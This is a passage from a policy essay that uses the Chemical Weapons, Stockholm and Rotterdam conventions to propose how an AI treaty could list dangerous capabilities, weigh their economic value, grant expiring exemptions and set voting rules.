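Phosgene killed tens of thousands of soldiers in the First World War, but factories also use it to make plastics, in quantities far above the one-tonne limit for Schedule 1 chemicals. The OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals, Schedule 3* lists both phosgene and hydrogen cyanide. A factory that makes 150 tonnes of phosgene a year has to declare only a broad range for the amount, and is not subject to Schedule 3 inspections. If it makes 300 tonnes, inspectors may select it at random for a visit of up to 24 hours, with five days' notice. A country that wants a small amount of nerve agent for testing gas masks faces much stricter rules. It normally has to make the agent at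 one small facility, with no reactor larger than 100 litres, and inspectors monitor the site with their own instruments.

In this system, a dangerous chemical can get lighter controls because it is useful, but nothing in the guidelines makes usefulness a reason to leave it off all three schedules. To judge usefulness, delegates only have to determine whether industry makes a chemical such as phosgene on a large scale, not how much it adds to the economy. However, the guidelines don't rank the criteria, so they give delegates little help with a chemical that is both extremely deadly and fairly useful.

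States have also taken a chemical's value into account after listing it. Saxitoxin, a shellfish poison, is in Schedule 1, and states must normally give 30 days' notice before transferring it to one another. An added paragraph now lets them give notice as late as the time of transfer if they are sending 5 milligrams or less for medical or diagnostic purposes. Hospital laboratories no longer have to wait a month for it, and 5 milligrams is too little for military use.

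The schedules change slowly. OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022) reports that the Annex on Chemicals first changed in 2019, 22 years after the convention entered into force. That November, the conference added entries to Schedule 1, which took effect the following June, according to Costanzi Research. The convention can work with such an old list because its general ban also covers weapons made from unlisted chemicals. An AI treaty that relied on its list alone would have a gap whenever developers discovered a new dangerous capability. Drafters who copy the schedules should therefore copy the general ban too, for instance by prohibiting the use of any AI system to build weapons of mass destruction.

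### What graded schedules would look like for AI

The strictest AI schedule would cover abilities with almost no peaceful use, such as guiding an untrained person through making a nerve agent. Only safety testers and defence laboratories would have a good reason to work with a model that can do this. States could allow this work at a few approved sites, limit the number of copies of the weights and notify the secretariat before moving a copy.

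A middle schedule would cover dangerous abilities with a specialised market, such as AI planning of chemical syntheses. Providers would declare their systems, verify their customers, log queries and receive inspectors. Nobody could send the weights to a country outside the treaty. The lightest schedule would cover widely used abilities, such as writing software. Large developers would file a yearly declaration and accept random audits.

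These controls would work fairly well for AI, but the usefulness criterion wouldn't. Few of the deadliest chemicals have a large market, so Schedule 1 costs industry little. With general-purpose AI, the training that makes a model better at paid work also tends to make it better at planning attacks. A model that could do most office jobs and help to build a bioweapon would soon be widely used, and delegates could cite that use as a reason to put it in the lightest schedule. An AI treaty should therefore let the conference move a useful capability to a lighter schedule only if the lighter controls would still keep the risk below the upper limit.

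Quantity also matters less for AI than for chemicals. The harm someone can do with phosgene depends on how much they have, so it makes sense for inspectors to concentrate on the largest factories. A thief who copies a model's weights gets the whole capability, whatever the size of the company that held them. The security rules in an AI schedule should therefore be the same for small providers as for large ones, even if small ones file less paperwork.

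Finally, developers could manipulate any simple measure of use. The obvious substitute for tonnes is the number of customers. A company that expected the committee to examine its model could give it away for six months, sign up 100 million people and then ask for the lightest schedule. The committee could prevent this by asking what those people would lose under stricter controls. That is a much harder question than whether industry makes a chemical in bulk, and the Stockholm Convention has a separate stage for it.

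### How the Stockholm Convention puts danger first

Article 8 of the *Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants (POPs)* (Secretariat of the Stockholm Convention, 2020) divides the review of a proposal into stages. In the first stage, screening, the review committee applies the criteria in Annex D to a member state's proposal.

The committee considers whether the chemical lasts, builds up in living things, travels far and does harm. Annex D sets numerical thresholds for most of these criteria. A chemical counts as persistent if its half-life is more than two months in water, or more than six months in soil or sediment. It counts as building up if its concentration in aquatic animals is more than 5,000 times that in the water around them. A chemical that travels by air should have a half-life there of more than two days. The committee applies the criteria flexibly and can accept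 other evidence, but none of the criteria concerns how useful the chemical is.

If the chemical passes, the committee writes a risk profile under Annex E, which covers production, releases, exposure and toxicity. The profile includes the chemical's uses, but only because they help explain how it gets into the environment. The committee then decides whether the chemical is likely to do significant harm far from its source, "such that global action is warranted".

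The Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee asks for socio-economic information under Annex F only after it finds that a chemical is likely to cause significant harm through long-range transport. The committee's *Chlorpyrifos RME for comments* (2024) follows this order. After making that finding for chlorpyrifos, an insecticide, the committee invited information on the economic and social effects of possible controls and used it to evaluate those controls. At the end of this stage, the committee recommends whether to list the chemical and in which annex. States must eliminate chemicals in Annex A, restrict those in Annex B and reduce accidental releases of those in Annex C. The conference makes the final decision and specifies the controls.

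When the committee decides whether global action is warranted, "lack of full scientific certainty shall not prevent the proposal from proceeding". The conference must later decide on the listing "in a precautionary manner". If the committee sets a proposal aside twice, a state can challenge that decision, and the conference then judges the proposal on the screening criteria or the risk profile, not on the chemical's market value.

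Danger and value are not fully separated, however. The conference receives the Annex F information before it decides whether to list a chemical, so it could refuse because the chemical is too valuable. Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on UN environmental talks, notes in its *Summary report, 28 April* (2025) that members take pride in never having overturned a recommendation of the committee. An AI treaty can't count on developing such a custom. Two separate decisions would be safer. The conference would first consider the danger finding alone and, if it agreed, list the capability with a duty to report. It would then use the economic evidence to decide whether to require anything stricter.

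The Stockholm procedure is also slow. The committee spent ten years on short-chain chlorinated paraffins, a widely used group of industrial chemicals, before recommending listing them. A new listing then takes effect a year after states receive formal notice. An AI committee would need deadlines measured in weeks for the danger finding. The economic stage could take longer, because the reporting duty would already apply, but a capability above the upper limit on risk would need a strict temporary control in the meantime.

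### The 2025 conference

The conference met in Geneva in April and May 2025 and agreed to list all three substances before it for elimination, with exemptions for each. The substances were chlorpyrifos, medium-chain chlorinated paraffins (MCCPs), which make plastics flexible, and long-chain perfluorocarboxylic acids (LC-PFCAs), which repel water and grease.

The committee had already recommended some exemptions for chlorpyrifos. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23–27 September 2024* (2024) describes them as covering some pests on specific crops, ticks in cattle, and insects that attack wood in building foundations. At the conference, governments asked for more. Russia wanted to keep using chlorpyrifos on rapeseed and Costa Rica on pineapples, according to Down To Earth's *Countries list hazardous chlorpyrifos for elimination with 22 exemptions under Stockholm Convention*. Of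 the 22 exemptions in the final decision, 18 cover particular pests on particular crops. The other four cover locusts, leaf-cutting ants, cattle ticks and insects that attack wood.

The MCCP exemptions are even more varied. They include conveyor belts in underground coal mines, cables in medical devices, leather treatment and markings on ammunition, and some last until 2041. But the conference narrowed several of them. For example, builders can still use flexible PVC that contains MCCPs, but not for floors or wallpaper in homes.

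The committee had looked for alternatives for every use it could identify, and it had not found many of these exemptions necessary. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports one delegate's complaint that the requests bypassed the committee and made its work "seem irrelevant". The EU asked members to stop the practice, although an observer recalled that the EU had requested exemptions for defence uses of MCCPs itself. Governments that wanted to keep chlorpyrifos argued that they had no proven alternatives and that food supplies were at risk. Some of these requests may well have been justified, since a committee in Rome can't know every pest in every country, but the committee never had the chance to check them.

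Some of the arguments were about danger rather than value. *India*, from the trade publication AgriBusiness Global, sets out a case for India's exemption based on claims that chlorpyrifos breaks down quickly in the country's heat and that no data show it travelling from India to the Arctic. These claims concern persistence and long-range transport, which the committee had already considered when it judged the danger.

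The conference also reopened an old listing for the first time. It had agreed in 2023 to eliminate UV-328, which protects plastics from ultraviolet light. During the review, the airline industry had wrongly assured the committee that it was already switching to alternatives in sealing tape and adhesives. Nearly 4,000 aircraft bound for more than 60 countries turned out to contain 8 or 9 grams of UV-328 each. The total was at most 36 kilograms, but countries waiting for new aircraft risked breaking the treaty, and several had opted out of the whole listing to avoid this.

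Ethiopia proposed a new exemption for these aircraft uses, and the conference agreed to one that expires by the end of 2030. The conference asked states that use the exemption to report every year, and strongly urged members not to add exemptions this way again. Delegates feared that industries would otherwise ignore the committee and request exemptions years later. Companies had understated how much they needed the product in this case, whereas the usual worry about industry evidence is that they exaggerate.

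### An AI version of Annex F

The text of Annex F, which the Stockholm Convention's *Information on Socio-Economic Considerations* reproduces, is barely a page long. Its best feature is that it concerns the effects of possible controls, so it directs attention to forgone value. Most of its headings have an equivalent in AI. For the synthesis planner, the form might contain these questions:

- By how much would a reporting duty, a licence and a ban each reduce the risk, if every member applied them?
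- Who uses the planner now, and what would they lose under each control? Respondents should separate measured savings from forecasts, and lives from money.
- What could those users switch to, what would it cost, and how dangerous is the substitute?
- What would happen to copies of the weights that people already have? Annex F has a similar heading for old stocks of pesticide and contaminated land.
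- Which members could check compliance, and which would need help to do it?

The question about substitutes matters more than it may seem. When the conference discussed LC-PFCAs, it mainly debated how to stop manufacturers from replacing them with other chemicals in the same broad family. Requiring a licence for synthesis planners could similarly push chemists towards an unlisted general-purpose model that plans syntheses nearly as well and keeps no log.

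Under the Stockholm Convention, the committee invites answers from all member states and from observers, including industry and campaign groups. Governments may then consult their own public, as the UK government did in its *Request to inform substance risk management evaluation*. The secretariat's *Call for information and follow-up to the twenty-first meeting* (2025) included forms dated 8 October and due by 5 December, which gave respondents only about eight weeks.

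Two months is probably enough for AI companies, which keep detailed digital records, but the committee would have to ask others besides the developers. The airline industry was wrong about what was in its aircraft. An AI developer may know even less about how people use its model, because other companies build products on it for customers the developer never meets. Drug companies should report how many months the planner saves them, and cloud providers should report how much computing it uses. Security agencies are better placed to judge how a licence would affect terrorists. A developer's estimate of its product's value is useful, but the committee should not rely on it alone.

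The Stockholm committee judges both a chemical's danger and the alternatives to it. An AI treaty would do better to give the economic questions to a separate panel. The chemists who test the planner would then have no reason to worry about what their finding might cost, and the economists would have no influence over whether the planner counts as dangerous.

### Exemptions that expire

Under Article 4 of the Stockholm Convention, a state that wants to use a time-limited exemption must enter its name in a public register. Registrations normally expire five years after the listing takes effect, so a state that registers late gets less time. The conference can extend a registration by up to five years if the state justifies its continuing need. Once no state remains registered for an exemption, no state can register for it.

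An exemption only permits a use internationally, and each state can still forbid it at home. The South African government, for example, told its companies which of the 2025 exemptions they could apply for, but left out those for chlorpyrifos, which it had already banned.

AI exemptions could follow most of these rules, but five years is far too long. An exemption ending now would have begun in December 2021, before ChatGPT existed. One year would be more sensible. An exemption should also end early if its holder switches to a more capable model, because the committee assessed the danger of the old one. For example, a drug company could be allowed to use a planner to find medicines until the following December, provided the planner scores no higher than a stated limit on the committee's tests.

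Extensions need to be harder to get than the original exemption. South Korea had decided to replace firefighting foams that contain two listed groups of chemicals, but it hadn't finished by 2025. The conference gave it another four years, until June 2030, although many members were uneasy about the precedent. In an AI treaty, a state seeking an extension should have to report what the exempt companies did to reduce the danger during the first period, and each extension could be shorter than the last.

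Conditions on exempt uses matter even more for AI than for chemicals. The Stockholm rules on one of these foams prohibit its use in training exercises and allow it in tests only if the tester contains all releases. The equivalent for a synthesis planner would be to keep the weights on a secure server, log every query and admit only named chemists. An aircraft with 9 grams of UV-328 can release at most 9 grams, but one thief can take the planner's entire capability from a laboratory that holds the weights. Ten exempt laboratories with poor security could therefore be more dangerous than a thousand that use the planner through one well-protected server.

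An expiry date also makes sense only if someone can find a safer replacement. There may never be one for the planner, which uses the same skill to find medicines and nerve agents. The convention's rule for DDT, an insecticide that protects people from malaria, is a better model for such cases. It sets no end date for use against disease-carrying insects, but a country may use DDT only where it has no safe, effective and affordable local alternative. The conference reviews the need at least every three years, and in 2025 it found that DDT was still necessary in a few settings. A treaty could likewise give drug companies standing permission to use the planner under strict conditions, with a yearly review. Temporary exemptions would then be for companies that only need time to adapt.

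### Whether the dispute only moves to the exemptions

The 2025 conference suggests that a two-stage procedure moves much of the dispute to the exemptions. Governments with an interest in chlorpyrifos accepted the listing and then fought over which crops to exempt. IISD, the institute that publishes the bulletin, reports that the review committee was still debating whether exemptions were needed at its next meeting that autumn.

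But moving the dispute changes what governments have to argue. A state can oppose a listing just by saying that farmers need the chemical, but to get an exemption it has to name the pest and the crop, enter its name in a public register and justify itself again within a few years. Delegates agreed early on that they didn't want a general exemption for agriculture, so the ban covers every farm use not on the list of exceptions, which is a much better result than no listing.

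How much better depends on how much use the exemptions allow, which can't be judged from their number. Exemptions for eighteen combinations of crop and pest might cover 5% of the chlorpyrifos that farmers spray, or 80%. Before an AI conference votes on exemptions, the economic panel should estimate how much of the current use and risk would continue under them. If nearly all of both would continue, the control would have little effect.

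The treaty could also stop governments from bypassing the experts by sending any request first made at the conference to the economic panel, with the control applying while the panel considers it. A mistake like the one over UV-328 would justify a short emergency exemption, with a strict limit on the amount of use. A state with new evidence that a capability is less dangerous than the committee thought should be able to ask the committee to reconsider the listing, but not to use that evidence to get an exemption for its own companies, because if the evidence is right, the control should change for everybody.

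These rules would still fail if too many people had a good reason to ask for an exemption. In 2022, the conference listed PFHxS, a group of industrial chemicals, without any exemptions. The long lists of exemptions were for chlorpyrifos and MCCPs, which farms and factories use in many different ways. Software-writing AI has far more uses than either. If the conference banned it and then considered exemptions one by one, it would get requests from banks, hospitals and small businesses with websites, and most of them would have a reasonable case.

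Exemptions by use therefore suit strict controls on narrow capabilities, such as a ban on synthesis planners that exempts licensed drug laboratories. For a capability that almost everyone uses, the conference should choose a control that almost everyone can accept, such as audits of the developers, and apply it without exemptions. If the capability is too dangerous for such a control, exempting worthy users will not make it safe, and the conference has to decide openly whether to give up most of the capability's value.

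## Keeping benefit claims from blocking a listing

Drafters can decide when experts consider economic value, but they can't stop governments from considering it when they vote. Under the Rotterdam Convention on trade in hazardous chemicals, in force since 2004, for example, the criteria for listing a chemical give no weight to its benefits, and listing a chemical doesn't ban it. A handful of governments have still kept chrysotile asbestos off the list for almost twenty years, and several of them openly gave economic reasons.

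### How the Rotterdam Convention lists a chemical

The convention helps countries decide which dangerous chemicals to let in. Once a chemical is on the list, Annex III, each member declares whether it accepts imports, and exporting countries must make their companies comply with that decision. A country that wants to keep importing the chemical can say so. By May 2025 the list covered 56 chemicals.

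The process normally starts when governments report that they have banned or severely restricted a chemical at home. The *Rotterdam Convention*, published by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, then requires a review committee to confirm that each government acted to protect health or the environment and relied on an evaluation of the risks under its own conditions. The committee also considers whether the restriction reduced use or risk, whether the same reasons apply elsewhere, and whether companies still trade the chemical internationally. If reports from two different regions pass, the committee recommends listing the chemical.

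Economic value has almost no place in this review. A government that reports a ban may attach an assessment of the ban's social and economic effects, but no criterion requires the committee to use it. Governments that oppose a listing have no equivalent form, so they can bring unchecked economic arguments to the conference.

One criterion requires the committee to take into account that intentional misuse is not, by itself, an adequate reason to list a chemical. This would do serious harm in an AI treaty, because intentional misuse is the main reason to worry about a synthesis planner. The criterion is sensible for pesticides, since people can poison one another with many ordinary products.

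If the committee can't agree, it can decide by a two-thirds majority. The conference can't, because Article 22 requires consensus to add a chemical to Annex III. The new entry then binds every member. For most other changes to the annexes, the same article allows a three-fourths vote, and each member then has a year to declare that it can't accept the change, as the secretariat explains in the Rotterdam Convention's *Amendments*. The negotiators therefore knew how to avoid a veto but chose to keep one for adding chemicals to the list.

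### Chrysotile asbestos

Annex III includes five forms of asbestos, a fire-resistant mineral used in construction, but not chrysotile, or white asbestos, which the World Health Organization (WHO) recognises as a carcinogen. Members agreed in 2006 that chrysotile met the criteria but have never reached consensus on listing it. Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) calls the chrysotile proposal the longest-running of those blocked in the committee.

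Nebehay reported for Reuters in 2011 that Canada, Ukraine, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Vietnam had raised problems with listing asbestos. Canada's prime minister, Stephen Harper, had defended asbestos exports that spring while seeking votes in Quebec, the province that produced them. At the same meeting, members listed three pesticides by consensus, so the procedure could work when no government objected strongly enough to block a listing.

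By 2025 most of the objectors had changed. *BRS Conventions COPs Highlights* (Allan, Dubrova and colleagues, 2025) records that 33 countries and the EU spoke in favour of listing chrysotile. Russia and Kyrgyzstan said there was no evidence that it is harmful, and Kazakhstan considered the evidence insufficient. India, Belarus, Laos and Kyrgyzstan cited chrysotile's importance to their economies, while Zimbabwe wanted to wait for new evidence. An employers' confederation from Kazakhstan spoke about jobs in the cement industry. Australian trade unions said asbestos-related disease kills more than 200,000 people a year.

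The conference had welcomed Belarus as a new member only days earlier. Under a consensus rule, every country that joins brings another possible veto.

The Council of the European Union's *Outcome of the Triple Conference of the Parties* (2025) counts six objectors, leaving out Laos, and notes that economic importance isn't among the convention's criteria. Objecting on that ground was therefore out of order, but it still blocked the listing. Even with Laos included, the objectors made up about 4% of the convention's 167 members.

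The criteria have partly worked. They produced a finding in 2006 that members still cite, and they have helped dozens of other chemicals onto the list. Economic interests may not explain every objection, because some governments disputed the science. But governments seemed to object mainly where their own industries had something to lose. At one conference, Argentina, Paraguay and Ecuador supported listing chrysotile but opposed listing the weedkiller paraquat. Kyrgyzstan opposed listing chrysotile but supported listing the insecticide carbosulfan.

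Governments still considered economic value when they voted, even though the criteria left it out. Leaving it out may even have made the debate less honest, because if the only proper objection is that the evidence is weak, a government worried about jobs has a reason to present that worry as scientific doubt. Kyrgyzstan raised both economic and scientific objections.

Blocking a listing can also mislead people outside the conference. The Swiss labour charity Solidar Suisse and some unions suggested that the asbestos lobby cites the failure to list chrysotile as evidence that it is safe to use. An AI developer could make the same argument about a capability that the conference had declined to list, even if the review committee had found it dangerous.

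### Farmers, certifiers and the claim that listing is a ban

The 2025 conference considered ten chemicals, listing two and deferring eight. The deferred chemicals were all pesticides except chrysotile and mercury, and the debate over the pesticides was mostly about farming.

According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 6 May 2025* (2025), Malawi, Kenya and Iran said they couldn't support listing the weedkiller acetochlor until there were viable alternatives. Six Latin American and Caribbean countries opposed listing certain paraquat products, and some warned of harm to food security and farmers' livelihoods. Campaign groups answered that 72 countries had banned paraquat without any proven effect on agricultural production. CropLife International, which represents pesticide makers, objected to the evidence instead, arguing that Malaysia hadn't based its restriction of paraquat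 on a risk evaluation (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025).

The objectors say alternatives to paraquat matter because other organisations treat a listing as a ban. Argentina, Paraguay, Guatemala and Venezuela accepted that a Rotterdam listing itself prohibits nothing, but said that private certifiers refuse to approve crops grown with listed pesticides. A farmer who can't get a certificate may lose access to foreign buyers.

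There is some truth to this. Earth Negotiations Bulletin notes that FAO's code of conduct treats the pesticides in Annex III as highly hazardous, and that a separate global framework aims to end the use of highly hazardous pesticides in agriculture by 2035. Even specialists mistake listing for a ban. Chemistry World's *Action on white asbestos blocked by top exporters* described an earlier failure to list chrysotile as a failure to ban it.

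However, observers at the 2025 conference said that the major certifiers had already designated the unlisted chemicals as hazardous. If so, blocking the listings did nothing for farmers who needed certificates. Delegates asked for experts from FAO and the WHO, but none were available, so the dispute continued. The conference eventually invited a joint FAO and WHO expert group to discuss whether Annex III should count in defining a highly hazardous pesticide. This was sensible because it addressed the definition behind the complaint and left the list alone.

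An AI treaty could have the same problem. If the conference listed software-writing AI with only a duty to report, an insurer might still refuse to cover companies that used it, and a cautious ministry might stop buying it. Drafters can reduce this risk by giving each grade of control its own name, so that people don't confuse a reporting list with a list of banned systems. They should also have economists at the conference who can say whether insurers are refusing cover.

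### Producers and users

In 2025 the conference listed two chemicals, carbosulfan and a concentrated form of the pesticide fenthion, that had each waited eight to ten years. Countries that used them had previously blocked their listing. Earth Negotiations Bulletin finds that producer countries are holding up almost all the chemicals still waiting to be listed. The Council of the European Union instead attributes the pesticide dispute to the concerns of a few countries that use the chemicals on their farms. Both accounts can be true of a country that makes a pesticide and also sprays it.

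The fenthion case suggests why the difference matters. African countries spray fenthion on quelea, birds that eat grain crops, and earlier opponents of listing it had said they had no other way to control the birds. Before the 2025 conference, the secretariat held a webinar on alternatives. Allan and colleagues report that one experienced observer wondered whether this kind of help had changed governments' minds. Others suspected nobody was making fenthion any more, though the observer said companies still were.

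Users who object to a listing because they lack an alternative have no reason to object once a good one exists, but producers then have more reason to object because the alternative takes their customers. This is discouraging for AI because the countries with the most to lose from a listing would often be those whose companies make the system.

### The dispute over a socio-economic stage

Some members want the Rotterdam Convention to consider economic effects formally. In 2023, Brazil proposed a working group on the indirect economic and trade effects of listing. The conference instead asked members and observers to send information about those effects, and about the cost of doing nothing, by June 2024. Two years later, one observer complained that members who claimed listing harmed trade still couldn't systematically prove it.

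At the 2025 conference, some delegates suggested considering socio-economic effects, as the Stockholm Convention's committee does. Brazil proposed a permanent committee on the convention's effectiveness, which would help countries prepare stronger reports before the experts reviewed them. Brazil thought the existing committee kept recommending chemicals on the basis of poor national decisions. Opponents of the plan answered that the existing committee was doing its job and that the problem arose when a few governments rejected its advice. They also said the two conventions have different purposes, and one group refused to accept anything that would complicate listing. Most members rejected Brazil's plan.

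The opponents were probably right about the Rotterdam Convention. Under the Stockholm Convention, economic evidence helps members decide which uses to exempt from a ban. A Rotterdam listing always has the same mild consequence, so economic evidence could only help them decide whether to list at all. As long as any member can veto a listing, an economic study would mainly give objectors another document to cite.

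Russia asked for an exemption from the Stockholm Convention's ban on the insecticide chlorpyrifos and did not block the ban. Days later, it opposed listing chlorpyrifos under the Rotterdam Convention, and members failed to agree even to share information about it when it is traded. One likely reason for the difference is that governments could negotiate over the ban but could only accept or block the Rotterdam listing.

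An AI treaty with graded controls could reasonably include a stage for considering economic effects after the listing decision, as long as the conference could end that stage by vote.

### The 2023 attempt to get around the veto

In 2023, members of the Rotterdam Convention came close to creating a way around the veto. Switzerland and its co-sponsors proposed a new Annex VIII for chemicals that the committee had recommended but the conference couldn't agree to list. Members that ratified the change could have added a chemical to the new annex by a three-fourths vote if they failed to reach consensus.

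The debate was mostly about procedure. Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2023) reports that delegates spent two days arguing over who should chair the discussions. On the last day Nigeria called for a vote. Russia twice challenged the president's decision to hold one, and each challenge required a separate secret ballot. When members voted on the proposal itself, 92 of 132 (70%) supported it, seven votes short of the 75% it needed to pass.

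India said that the 40 opponents represented more than half the world's population. The ballot was secret, so nobody could check this, but it is plausible because India and China had both spoken against holding the vote. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2023), an observer from the United States warned against setting a troubling precedent and asked for more effort to reach consensus. These objections are reasonable, because when each country has one vote, the winning side can represent less than half the world's population, and governments that lose may not carry out the decision.

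Some governments also like having a veto even when they dislike how others use it. Argentina and Brazil defended consensus in 2023, then spoke in favour of listing chrysotile asbestos in 2025. A government that finds the asbestos veto indefensible may still want to be able to block a future listing that would affect its farmers.

Even if the vote had succeeded, three-fourths of the members would have had to ratify the amendment before it took effect, according to Rotterdam Convention (2023), a brochure on the proposal. That is about 125 countries, and only 92 voted for it. Drafters of an AI treaty should settle the voting rule at the beginning, because once every member has a veto, the members who value theirs can usually stop the others from removing it.

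### Who could block an AI listing

Opposition to a listing would be easier to organise in AI than in chemicals, because a few companies in a few countries build the most capable systems. MIRI's draft treaty gives the United States and China each a veto over changes to its thresholds, so a company that wanted to prevent a listing might need to persuade only one of them.

The companies also hold much of the evidence. Doctors could study asbestos without help from the mines, but a review committee needs the developer's permission to examine a new closed model. The developer also holds the usage records. It could therefore supply the economic case against listing while controlling how thoroughly the committee tests for danger.

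In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026), OpenAI asks American policymakers for compulsory government evaluation of the most capable models before release, annual independent audits, incident reports and enforceable penalties. It also wants democratic governments, not companies, to decide the pace of AI development. But under this proposal the evaluator, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), could only recommend safeguards, not block a release. If CAISI missed its deadline for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

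OpenAI accepts a good deal of scrutiny but wants to keep the final decision on release. It has a fair point that a new institution needs time to build expertise, and a slow evaluator could needlessly delay useful products. The proposal concerns American law and doesn't mention listing. But if the United States took the same position into treaty talks, it would probably accept a listing that led to tests and publicity and resist one that could stop a release.

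Not all developers oppose restrictions. Besides delaying its own training, Anthropic has called for a waiting period across the whole industry. A company that wants to slow down has good reason to support a treaty that also binds its competitors. It may also have less admirable reasons. For example, a developer of closed models might gain customers if the conference restricted open ones. The committee should therefore check companies' claims about danger as carefully as their claims about benefit.

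### Majority votes and opt-outs

Replacing consensus with a three-fourths vote would make it much harder to block a listing. If all 167 Rotterdam members voted, opponents would need 42 votes instead of the one they need now. The six or seven governments that opposed listing chrysotile in 2025 would have lost unless many of the members that stayed silent also opposed it.

In an AI treaty, a majority might vote to list a capability and still achieve little. If 165 countries listed it and the two countries whose companies had developed it refused to comply, the control would not apply to those companies. Drafters could require the majority to include countries with at least half the world's AI computing power. But if one country had more than half, that rule would restore its veto.

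An opt-out is usually a better concession than a veto, because it exempts only the government that uses it, while a veto blocks the listing for everyone. Outvoted governments can leave a treaty anyway. Under the Rotterdam Convention, for example, a member can withdraw with a year's notice once it has belonged for three years. A government that opts out of one entry stays a member, attends meetings and remains bound by every other entry.

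The cost is that developers might move to a country that has opted out, or that other governments might opt out to protect their own companies. Three limits would help:

- A government could opt out of a licence or a ban but never of the duty to report, so other members would still know which systems exist.
- It would have to declare the opt-out within 30 days, instead of the year that the Rotterdam Convention allows for its other annexes, and publish its reasons.
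- The opt-out would expire after a year unless the government renewed it.

Members could also refuse to send model weights or specialised chips to a country that had opted out, as the Chemical Weapons Convention restricts trade with non-members. But refusing would hurt the members too, and many would be unwilling to do it to the United States or China. No voting rule can solve this problem, but a majority rule with opt-outs would let a determined major power exempt only itself, rather than block the listing for every country as it could under consensus.

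### Deadlines and what happens when they pass

A deadline can help either side, depending on what happens when time runs out. In 2025 Kazakhstan, one of the governments blocking the listing of chrysotile, proposed dropping any agenda item that the conference hadn't completed after three ordinary meetings. Kazakhstan argued that this would save money and avoid repeated debates over outdated evidence, and that members could reintroduce an item with new data. Campaign groups said it would reward blocking. The EU had already decided to oppose such a change (Council of the European Union, *Council Decision (EU) 2025/860*, 2025). It joined Colombia and others in suggesting that members vote after three failed attempts instead. Kazakhstan later withdrew its proposal.

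| Rule | What happens when time runs out | Who gains from delay |
|---|---|---|
| Rotterdam Convention today | The item goes on the next meeting's agenda | Objectors |
| Kazakhstan's proposal | The item leaves the agenda after three meetings | Objectors, who could end the matter by waiting |
| Suggestion by Colombia, the EU and others | Members vote after three attempts | Objectors, but only until the vote |
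| OpenAI's proposal for American law | The developer may release the model | The developer |
| Provisional listing | A light control continues | Supporters of the listing |

The Rotterdam conference meets every two years, so even a vote at the third attempt would come four years after the first attempt. An AI conference would need to vote within weeks of the committee's advice, at a special meeting if necessary.

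*Provisional listing* covers the period before that vote. A light control applies as soon as the review committee finds a capability dangerous, and it stays in force until the conference decides. Objectors then have a reason to want a prompt decision, and they have to win a vote to lift the control.

Provisional listing is safe only if the provisional control is cheap. The synthesis planner is worth $10 billion a year to drug companies. If a reporting duty costs them $10 million a year and a licence costs $200 million, a listing that the conference rejects after six months will have cost them $5 million under the reporting duty or $100 million under the licence. Provisional listing should therefore require only reporting and a delay in releasing model weights, except for capabilities above the upper limit on risk.

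The provisional control should start when the committee reaches its finding, not when a government proposes a listing. Otherwise a government could restrict a foreign competitor's product just by proposing to list it. Because the committee's finding would trigger the control, governments would fight harder over who sits on the committee. In 2025, Russia and Belarus blocked their region's candidates for posts under three chemical treaties, and the conference then lacked the quorum to resolve the matter. Sixteen posts, including some on the Rotterdam review committee, had no candidate. An AI treaty should let committee members stay until someone replaces them, and let a region choose its candidates by majority.

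### Making benefit claims testable

Voting rules limit what a weak economic argument can achieve, but the conference also needs to recognise strong ones. Companies and governments should file their evidence of benefit with the economic panel while the review committee is still testing for danger. The committee wouldn't see this evidence, and the panel would be ready when the conference chose a control. If a company could have filed a claim on time and didn't, the conference shouldn't lighten the control because of that claim, except after an honest mistake like the one over UV-328.

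The panel also needs the right to check developers' benefit claims. If a developer says that its planner saves drug companies three months per project, auditors should be able to look at usage records and question customers they have chosen themselves. Companies will object that this exposes trade secrets, and sometimes they will be right. The Rotterdam Convention is a useful precedent because its members can't treat the information in a notification, including any socio-economic assessment, as confidential. An AI treaty could let auditors see the detailed records in private and publish only the totals and the method.

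Everyone who gives evidence should declare who pays them and what they would gain or lose from a listing. At the 2025 debate on chrysotile, unions spoke on both sides, and one of those against listing was an international alliance with "Chrysotile" in its name. Most speakers' interests are harder to guess, and declaring them takes little effort. Excluding everyone with an interest would be a mistake, because many of the people who understand advanced AI systems have worked for the companies that build them.

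Whoever wants a lighter control because of a benefit should have to prove the benefit. The Rotterdam Convention effectively does the opposite, since a government can block a listing by asserting that farmers will suffer, even if the listing's supporters show otherwise. In an AI treaty, the ordinary control for a given level of danger would apply unless the claimant showed what people would lose under it and why a lighter control would still be safe enough.

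This rule favours existing benefits over those that nobody can document yet, such as an undiscovered cure. The panel should therefore accept forecasts, but a control lightened because of a forecast should return to its ordinary level after a year unless the benefit has started to appear. The rule also favours claimants who can afford economists, so the secretariat would have to pay for studies in countries that can't.

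## Protecting developing states' access

Most countries that can't pay for economic studies don't build advanced AI either. They could lose access to a capability because of a list that other governments wrote, and they may have no domestic company that could request an exemption.

Suppose a university in Malawi uses the synthesis planner to look for a cheaper malaria drug, and the conference decides that users need a licence. Suppose also that meeting the licence's security rules costs every user $200,000 a year. That is $2,000 per project for a drug company with 100 projects, but $100,000 per project for the university, which has two. The company keeps using the planner, and the university gives it up. The developer may also stop serving Malawi altogether, because checking a small university takes as long as checking a large company and brings in much less money.

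Misuse could also hurt Malawi more than most countries. A nerve agent made with the planner would kill more of its victims in a city with few intensive-care beds. People who lose their savings to a fake bank page may not be refunded by their bank. The government can't regulate a developer on another continent, so it depends on other countries to do so. A weak treaty might give Malawi better access but worse protection, and it isn't obvious whether its government should prefer access or protection.

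Drug control is the closest test of this trade-off, because the morphine that hospitals give cancer patients also causes addiction and deaths. Governments have listed drugs by treaty for decades, and the effects on poorer countries are fairly well documented.

### Who decides which drugs to control

The United Nations' *Convention on Psychotropic Substances* (1971) covers mind-altering drugs such as LSD and divides the listing decision between medical experts and governments. When a member state proposes a drug, the WHO assesses whether it causes dependence or similar harm, and whether people abuse it enough to create a public health problem. The WHO also reports how useful the drug is in medical treatment. The Commission on Narcotic Drugs, a body of 53 governments, then decides by a two-thirds majority whether to add the drug to one of four schedules.

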